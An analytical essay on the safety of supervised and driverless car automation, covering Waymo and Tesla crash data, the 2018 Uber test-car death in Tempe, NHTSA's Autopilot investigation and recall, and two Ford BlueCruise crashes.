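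That share is weak evidence of how dangerous Teslas are. Tesla's cars automatically report crashes to the company, while many other manufacturers may learn of a crash only from a customer complaint, a lawyer or the police. Suppose two companies' systems each have 1,000 reportable crashes over the same distance. If one company learns of 950 and the other of 100, the first will look nearly ten times as dangerous in the database.

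Even complete reports would not give a crash rate, because the database does not record how far people drive with each system on. Tesla owners drive billions of miles a year with theirs on, so we should expect many crashes even if the system were very safe. The reports are useful for finding patterns, such as repeated collisions with parked emergency vehicles, and for choosing which crashes to investigate.

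### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's driverless taxis have no human supervisor on board. Remote staff can give advice when a car's software can't resolve a situation, but nobody watches the road continuously, ready to brake. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven over 270 million miles this way in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, whoever was at fault. The company puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

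These results have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo's own figures to March 2026 show 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's comparison is much fairer than Tesla's, although that last figure is very similar to Tesla's one major collision per 5.3 million miles, which is 88 per cent fewer than the "U.S. average". Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, using human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude motorways. Tesla compares mostly motorway driving with all driving in the country. In both comparisons, the human drivers include people in old cars.

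The Waymo data is also limited, because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance and because catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo's record on injuries is therefore far more certain than its record on deaths.

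Waymo has shown that a machine can drive more safely than people in these cities without anyone on board to catch its mistakes, so not every automated car needs a human behind the wheel. This doesn't mean that other cars, such as Teslas, would be safer without their supervisors, because a Waymo has lidar and radar as well as cameras, and it stays within a limited area.

The record also does not show that a supervisor would make a Waymo less safe. Waymo's cars had 185 injury crashes in 270 million miles, and other drivers were at fault in some of them. A supervisor would therefore have few errors to catch, and a small number of harmful overrides could outweigh the benefit of catching them. But data from cars without supervisors cannot show how often she would override the car.

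The most direct test would be to run the same car on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin may eventually allow a similar comparison. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. This fourfold difference may overstate the danger, because the Austin count can include slight bumps that Tesla's definition of a minor collision leaves out. A Tesla employee was also riding in the cars as a safety monitor during this period, so the count doesn't measure the effect of removing the supervisor. The mileage is also far too low to estimate the rate of serious crashes. At the rate Tesla reports for supervised FSD away from motorways, 800,000 miles would produce about 0.3 major collisions, and the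 company would need to drive about 30 million miles without monitors to expect ten.

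## The Uber test car death in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test car. Rafaela Vasquez, the 44-year-old safety operator, was alone in the car. Uber's test cars filmed their drivers as well as the road. Such footage sometimes lets investigators see what a supervisor was doing when she missed a machine's error, which crash rates cannot show.

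### The last six seconds

Uber's self-driving division had fitted its own sensors and software to a Volvo XC90. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The data in the table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*. Radar made the first detection, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, made the rest.

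| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
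| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its past positions, which can show that it is moving sideways. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. But Uber had designed the software to discard an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. After each change, the software usually treated Herzberg as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car, and neither prediction put her in the car's path.

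The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them.

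At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because false alarms could make the car brake violently. According to the NTSB, the car gave no alert until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that it alerted the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software planned only a gradual slowdown.

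Vasquez had looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg. She looked up again with about a second left, before the alert sounded. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles an hour before the impact, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

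About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. When it later failed without alerting her, on a road she knew well, she missed the failure.

### The safeguards Uber removed

The standard XC90 had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands.

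Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the stated limit for the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it.

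An ordinary XC90 with a driver equally distracted by her phone would therefore probably have missed Herzberg or hit her much more slowly than the test car did. This makes the test car a clear example of the weakened machine in the earlier model.

Uber deliberately made its replacement weaker, limiting braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the braking limit, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software recognised the emergency. Uber also let the car brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

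Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, a driver and a passenger who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. A colleague in the next seat might well have discouraged an operator from watching television, though she would have been only a partial check because she was often looking at the laptop. Uber also encouraged operators to report one another's violations, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report her.

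The remaining check was a camera pointed at the operator. Uber's Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, and supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It could not give investigators any record of how often it checked. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

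Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had

- changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on;
- removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash;
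- made the software keep an object's past positions after a change of classification, and consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere;
- put two people back in each car, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift;
- installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the data from the crash. This version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking in time to avoid her. The result is weak evidence of the software's general ability, because its developers already knew about the crash, but better evidence that Uber could have fixed these particular faults earlier.

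### Whether an attentive operator would have stopped

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact speed. When the radar first detected her, the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers don't usually look far to the side. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and she was entering the next lane, 74 metres ahead. The NTSB calculated that an operator could have waited up to another 1.9 seconds before braking fully and still stopped short of her.

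That figure looks too strict. The NTSB seems to have taken the time left before impact and subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. But a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one travelling at a constant speed. At 0.92 g (9 m/s²), the braking that police judged possible on that road, a car doing 45 mph stops in about 22 metres. The other 52 metres would have given the operator about 2.6 seconds to start braking. An operator who took 2.72 seconds, the average in Zhang's meta-analysis of takeover experiments, would have hit Herzberg at about 15 mph instead of 39.

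These calculations assume that the operator sees the pedestrian as soon as the road straightens. Marc Green, a specialist in human error who has worked as an expert witness, doubts this. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that very few supervisors would have avoided the collision even with their eyes on the road. Herzberg wore dark clothes, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she was walking into the road from the side at a place where drivers don't expect anyone. He concludes that Vasquez's looking away made no difference to the outcome.

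He is right that the NTSB's conclusion is uncertain. Four nights later, a police officer in the same car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 194 metres away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. In Victor's test-track experiments, many drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it. But "no difference" is too strong. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for an operator to see her. Even a late response would have reduced the impact speed, and Uber told its operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake so they could respond quickly.

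Green also treats the car as a Level 3 system that should have issued a timely takeover request. Such an alert might well have saved Herzberg, but Uber had not promised its operators an alert for every hazard. Its procedures required them to watch the road and intervene in emergencies, as a Level 2 driver must.

### Complacency, boredom or a broken rule

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. Another contributing factor was that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired; tests had found methamphetamine in her blood. The last was Arizona's weak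 oversight of testing. The state had set up a committee to oversee self-driving cars, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Green accepts most of the agency's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing, because the NTSB explains at length that people are very bad at monitoring reliable automation and then names one person's poor monitoring as the probable cause. In Green's view, 72 uneventful laps of the same route would have reduced anyone's vigilance. Uber had the time, knowledge and money to prevent this, but it removed the second operator instead. Green also calls the complacency label circular, because investigators infer complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash.

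If complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate warrants, the concept is not circular, because an investigator can measure checking without waiting for a crash. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same section of Mill Avenue. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She checked too little for unfinished software on city streets, and that would have been true even without a crash.

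Green has a better case against complacency as an explanation. It assumes that the car's good record had led the operator to relax, which investigators cannot establish from film of a single evening. They would need film of her earlier shifts to see whether she had watched the road in her first weeks and then gradually stopped, as some drivers in the IIHS trial seemed to do. Her 73 laps amount to only about 800 miles. She may have looked down because she trusted the car, because she was bored, or because she had learned that nobody checked.

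"Loss of vigilance" does not describe Vasquez's behaviour well either. Mackworth's participants missed signals while they were trying to see them. Vasquez's account on a video service began streaming a television programme at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, and was still streaming when the car hit Herzberg. If she was watching the programme, she chose to do so before the drive could have tired her. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and treated it as one of the most serious violations. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch video.

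Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports a different account from her lawyers, who said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a staff messaging app on a work phone on her knee. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no activity at the time. If she was reading work messages, her conduct was less frivolous and Uber bears more responsibility, but her eyes were off the road in either case.

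Green's argument about predictability and the NTSB's finding about Vasquez can both be right. If each of Uber's 254 Tempe operators had only a 5 per cent chance of regularly using a phone at the wheel, the company should have expected about 13 of them to do so, without knowing which. An employer can foresee that some of its staff will break a rule even if each of them is able to keep it. Uber had little excuse for not foreseeing this, because it had caught 18 operators even though it hardly checked.

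In a personal statement attached to the report, NTSB vice-chairman Bruce Landsberg also applied the label to Uber, writing "Automation complacency!" about its decision to remove the second person when testing seemed to be going well. Green quotes a similar line about Vasquez from that statement as though it were the NTSB's finding.

Green also makes the much stronger claim that no human could watch such a road attentively for 73 laps. Uber had cameras in its test cars, so it could have tested this by sampling film of other operators. If most of them regularly looked away for long periods, the job was probably beyond most people, but if nearly all of them watched the road, Vasquez was unusual. The NTSB reports no such comparison, and her case alone is not enough to show which is true.

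One crash also cannot provide a miss rate. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The list leaves out the errors that operators caught in time. In one listed incident, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and steered into a parked car. The override may have made things worse, but nobody can tell from the record what the software would have done.

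### Who took the blame

The NTSB does not assign fault, and under federal regulations its investigations are not meant to determine liability. Green thinks most readers will take "probable cause" as a verdict anyway. He suspects that the agency tends to pick the person closest to the accident as the cause, and cites a review of 27 of its investigations, 26 of which named a human cause. The Tempe report includes the software's failure to recognise Herzberg in its findings but not in its statement of probable cause.

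Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to Yavapai County because its prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter (Polk, 2019), and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain the decision further. She sent the question of other charges back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of the crash video, which she thought probably gave a false picture of events.

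In September 2020, Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates criticised prosecutors for charging only the person behind the wheel, and not her employer or the car's designers.

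In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern, in which people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. On this view, a company benefits from a nominal supervisor even if she catches few errors, because she can be held responsible for the ones she misses.

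The crumple zone idea fits the prosecution better than it fits the NTSB's report, which criticises Uber at much greater length than Vasquez. It also fits Vasquez only partly. She had no say over the disabled braking, the one-second pause or the number of people in the car, but she had working brakes, a clear view of the road and training for this kind of hazard, and she could have left her phone alone. The idea applies much better to an operator whose attention fades despite her efforts than to one who starts a television programme before setting off. Her guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility, since each party can be fully to blame for its own part in a death.

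Uber had given the defendant two jobs, watching the road and recording events on the tablet. The prosecutor Tiffany Brady nevertheless told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to keep her eyes on the road, Newsday reported. The second job made no difference in the last few seconds before the crash, when the tablet required nothing from her. But until about five months earlier, the person in the driver's seat had only needed to supervise the car, and Uber returned to that arrangement after Herzberg's death.

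## Investigations of Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

Vasquez was a paid operator, but most people who supervise Level 2 cars are ordinary owners. When they crash, two American agencies may investigate. The NTSB works out why a crash happened and recommends changes, but it can't require them. NHTSA can find that a car has a safety defect, which normally leads to a recall.

### Three Tesla crashes, 2016 to 2019

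In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot judged whether a driver was engaged by measuring torque, the slight twisting force that hands put on a steering wheel. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip but sensed torque for only 25 seconds in total. The agency asked six carmakers to find a better way to measure engagement and to stop their systems from working in unsuitable conditions.

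In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered into the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. This was a clear case of deliberate misuse, whereas at Williston investigators had inferred that the driver wasn't watching because he did nothing about an obvious hazard. The Mountain View crash led the NTSB to ask NHTSA to check Autopilot for defects and to help develop standards for driver monitoring systems.

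The March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one in Williston. A Model 3 on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing its path, and its driver did not respond, although an attentive driver would have had time to. The crash showed that this could still happen nearly three years later in a newer model. In all three cases, the NTSB found that the probable cause included inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

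### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the stage that can lead to a recall. By the end of August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that investigators studied video, data logs and crash recorders in depth for the earliest 446 of these crashes. For the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, and had video and logs for only some.

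| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| An early version of Full Self-Driving was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
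| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA set aside the 489 crashes in the last five rows and based its conclusions on the 467 in the first three.

The frontal collisions are the best evidence about silent failures. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in 8. The driver therefore had at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54 per cent. At 70 mph, a driver who responds in the average time of 2.72 seconds and then brakes hard needs almost exactly the distance the car covers in five seconds at that speed to stop. Most of the 59 crashes should therefore have been avoidable, at least for someone who recognised the hazard at once. In many of the other 50, an attentive driver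 could perhaps only have reduced the speed of the impact.

NHTSA measured these times after the crashes, when investigators already knew where to look. Marc Green's objection to the Tempe findings applies here too, because a driver who doesn't expect a lorry may not notice one that is visible on film. But that is a poor explanation for the 19 crashes in which the driver had more than ten seconds to react.

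Investigators could also work out how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82 per cent, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 per cent the driver steered that late or not at all. In at least 60 per cent, therefore, the driver must have done neither until the last second. In March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina hit a child who had just got off a school bus. That July, in Warrenton, Virginia, another Model Y struck a lorry turning across a rural highway, much as in the Williston crash seven years earlier.

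The figures are strong evidence that most of these drivers weren't supervising properly in the final seconds. They are much weaker evidence that Autopilot increased the number of such collisions, because NHTSA did not compare these drivers with people who hit something while driving a Tesla manually, some of whom would also have braked late or not at all.

In the 145 crashes on slippery roads, drivers could have done little in the last moments, because the car generally left its lane almost as soon as it lost its grip. They might have prevented the crashes by leaving Autopilot off. Tesla advised against using it in such conditions, but drivers could still switch it on.

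### Why drivers who passed Tesla's checks still crashed

NHTSA found that drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. A torque sensor detects a hand on the wheel, but a driver can rest a hand there while reading a message. On Victor's test track, most of the drivers who crashed after reminders to hold the wheel were holding it. Drivers can also touch the wheel when warned and then let go again. In one study of hands-on systems that the NTSB cites, drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

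Autopilot's steering also gave drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone. If a driver tried to adjust the car's course, the wheel resisted, and if she pushed harder, the automatic steering switched off. She could not move slightly away from a lorry in the next lane without turning it off. In the competing systems that NHTSA tested, the car let the driver adjust its course and then resumed steering by itself. The NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers stay more engaged when they can share the steering with the car, partly because such cars hold the lane less precisely and the driver can feel it.

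Autopilot combines automatic steering, which Tesla calls Autosteer, with a cruise control that manages speed. A firm enough tug on the wheel cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. This design contributed to 111 crashes in which drivers apparently turned off the steering by accident. Investigators examined 55 of these closely, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver had overridden the steering.

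In the supervision model, these crashes count as harmful overrides if Autopilot would otherwise have kept the car in its lane, which it presumably would have done in many cases. There were more than half as many of them as frontal collisions, although none was fatal. Harmful overrides are therefore a practical concern, but they depend heavily on design. These drivers had taken back part of the driving without realising it, rather than deliberately overruling a machine they distrusted.

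NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that placed few limits on its use. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

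### The recall and the query into whether it worked

Tesla agreed to a recall on 12 December 2023. It conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The company has always maintained that drivers are responsible. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Tesla tells owners the system can't drive the car itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times.

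Tesla's remedy was a software update sent to the cars. According to Teslarati, the update added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from motorways or near traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether the update made drivers watch the road more carefully.

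NHTSA doubted that the update was enough, and on the day it closed EA22-002 in April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars that fell into the same three categories. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA covered the cabin camera in its own tests, it could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). A driver who blocked the camera would presumably have faced the same weak check as before.

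The 20 crashes are hard to interpret because the true number was probably higher. Cars received the update at different times, reports can arrive weeks late, and NHTSA had only begun to look. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall is fewer than five a month, compared with about 17 a month in the last year of the earlier review, when NHTSA counted 216 in the three categories. As part of its query, which was meant to settle such questions, NHTSA demanded information from Tesla by 1 July 2024, with possible fines of up to $135.8 million, NBC DFW reported. It does not appear to have published a conclusion by December 2026.

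### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the American site Electrek. At the trial, Tesla blamed McGee entirely, arguing that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

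The jury's 33 per cent is a judgement about responsibility, not a measurement of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash. The jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death even though the driver had plainly stopped supervising the car. By contrast, prosecutors in the Tempe case charged only the person behind the wheel.

Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it, asking the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $129 million. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. The court does not appear to have ruled by December.

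### Open questions about Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

NHTSA has two investigations of Tesla's more ambitious system, FSD. The first concerns poor visibility, such as fog or glare. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars in March 2026. NHTSA (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect that poor visibility had impaired its cameras or warned the driver only just before impact. In some further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

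Fog blocks the driver's view as well as the camera's, so it is also when she is least able to catch the system's mistakes. But she can tell that it is foggy, and can slow down or switch the system off long before anything appears in the road.

The second investigation, from October 2025, concerns breaches of traffic law. NHTSA was examining 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a story from China's state news agency, Xinhua (新华社). In six of them, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. An attentive driver ought to supervise the car better here than in fog, because a red light is usually easy to see, but she may have only a moment to react if the car stops at the light and then sets off too early. Tesla did not comment on the investigation at the time, but it updated the software that week.

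Both investigations were still open in September 2026, when Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about sleeping drivers. He cited an NBC News report that identified 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera covered, or with drivers who wore sunglasses or hats to defeat it. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA responded immediately, and neither appears to have answered publicly since. Tesla says both Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

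Some people in the 43 videos may have been pretending to sleep, but if even a few were really asleep, Tesla's monitoring sometimes fails to detect sleeping drivers or detects them too slowly. The videos can't show how common sleeping is among drivers who cover billions of miles a year.

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. The driver told police that FSD was on. In a preliminary report in July, the NTSB said that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

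If the preliminary account is right, the Katy crash looks like a harmful override, because the software would presumably not have driven into a house at that speed. The driver may have pressed the accelerator while trying to brake, a mistake people also make in ordinary cars. The crash would count against supervised automation in particular if he was out of practice with the pedals, or if something the car did had startled him.

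A preliminary report does not determine the cause of a crash, and NHTSA opened its own inquiry into the Katy crash. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). The agency found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed. That makes a mechanical explanation for the Katy crash somewhat less likely, but the finding was not about that crash.

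### Whether Ford's drivers did better

Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise suggest that Tesla's design choices were not the whole reason for the kind of crash NHTSA found in its Autopilot review. BlueCruise had several of the safeguards that Autopilot lacked. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes, the hands-free mode worked only on approved motorways, and drivers could make small steering corrections without switching the system off. Yet within nine days in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

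Ford had deliberately limited how the car responded to stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, its cruise control did not slow the car for an object that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that the car might otherwise mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake suddenly in fast traffic. Emergency braking, a separate system, had no such cut-off, but it activated only when radar and camera data together produced a high-confidence detection. Ford said it would not expect current systems to recognise a stationary car at high speed in the dark, and that the rest of the industry was similarly cautious about false alarms.

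Ford may well have been right about false alarms, since braking hard for a bridge can also cause a crash. But its choice left the driver as almost the only protection against hitting a stopped car on a motorway at night, and the owner's manual did not specifically say so. A driver who had seen BlueCruise slow down behind hundreds of moving cars had good reason to expect it to slow down behind a stationary one.

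On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, a 44-year-old man was following the navigation screen to a charging station when his Ford hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds if no other traffic was in the way. In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the road for a total of one second. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

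The monitoring system nevertheless rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to alert a driver who looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds usually reset the timer. Under that rule, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 could spend 96 per cent of the time with their eyes off the road and never receive an alert.

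The driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Each alert evidently brought his eyes back to the road, but not for long enough. He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this because he was looking up every second or two.

At 3.16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman in Philadelphia was driving at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit when she hit two stopped cars, killing both drivers. One car had broken down, and the driver of the other had apparently stopped to help. The NTSB estimated the woman's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired.

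For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded that she was looking through the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from its camera two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified him as looking at the road. The camera, mounted on the steering column, could see the driver's eyes but not what was between them and the windscreen.

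The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence against supervised automation than the San Antonio crash, because a drunk driver speeding at three in the morning might have hit the same cars while driving by hand. BlueCruise may have made things worse by freeing her hands to use a phone. It also held a speed that left her about five seconds to see the stopped cars, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the driver was drunk, and he had a clean driving record and was using the system on an approved road, so he was much closer to the ordinary supervisor the system was built for.

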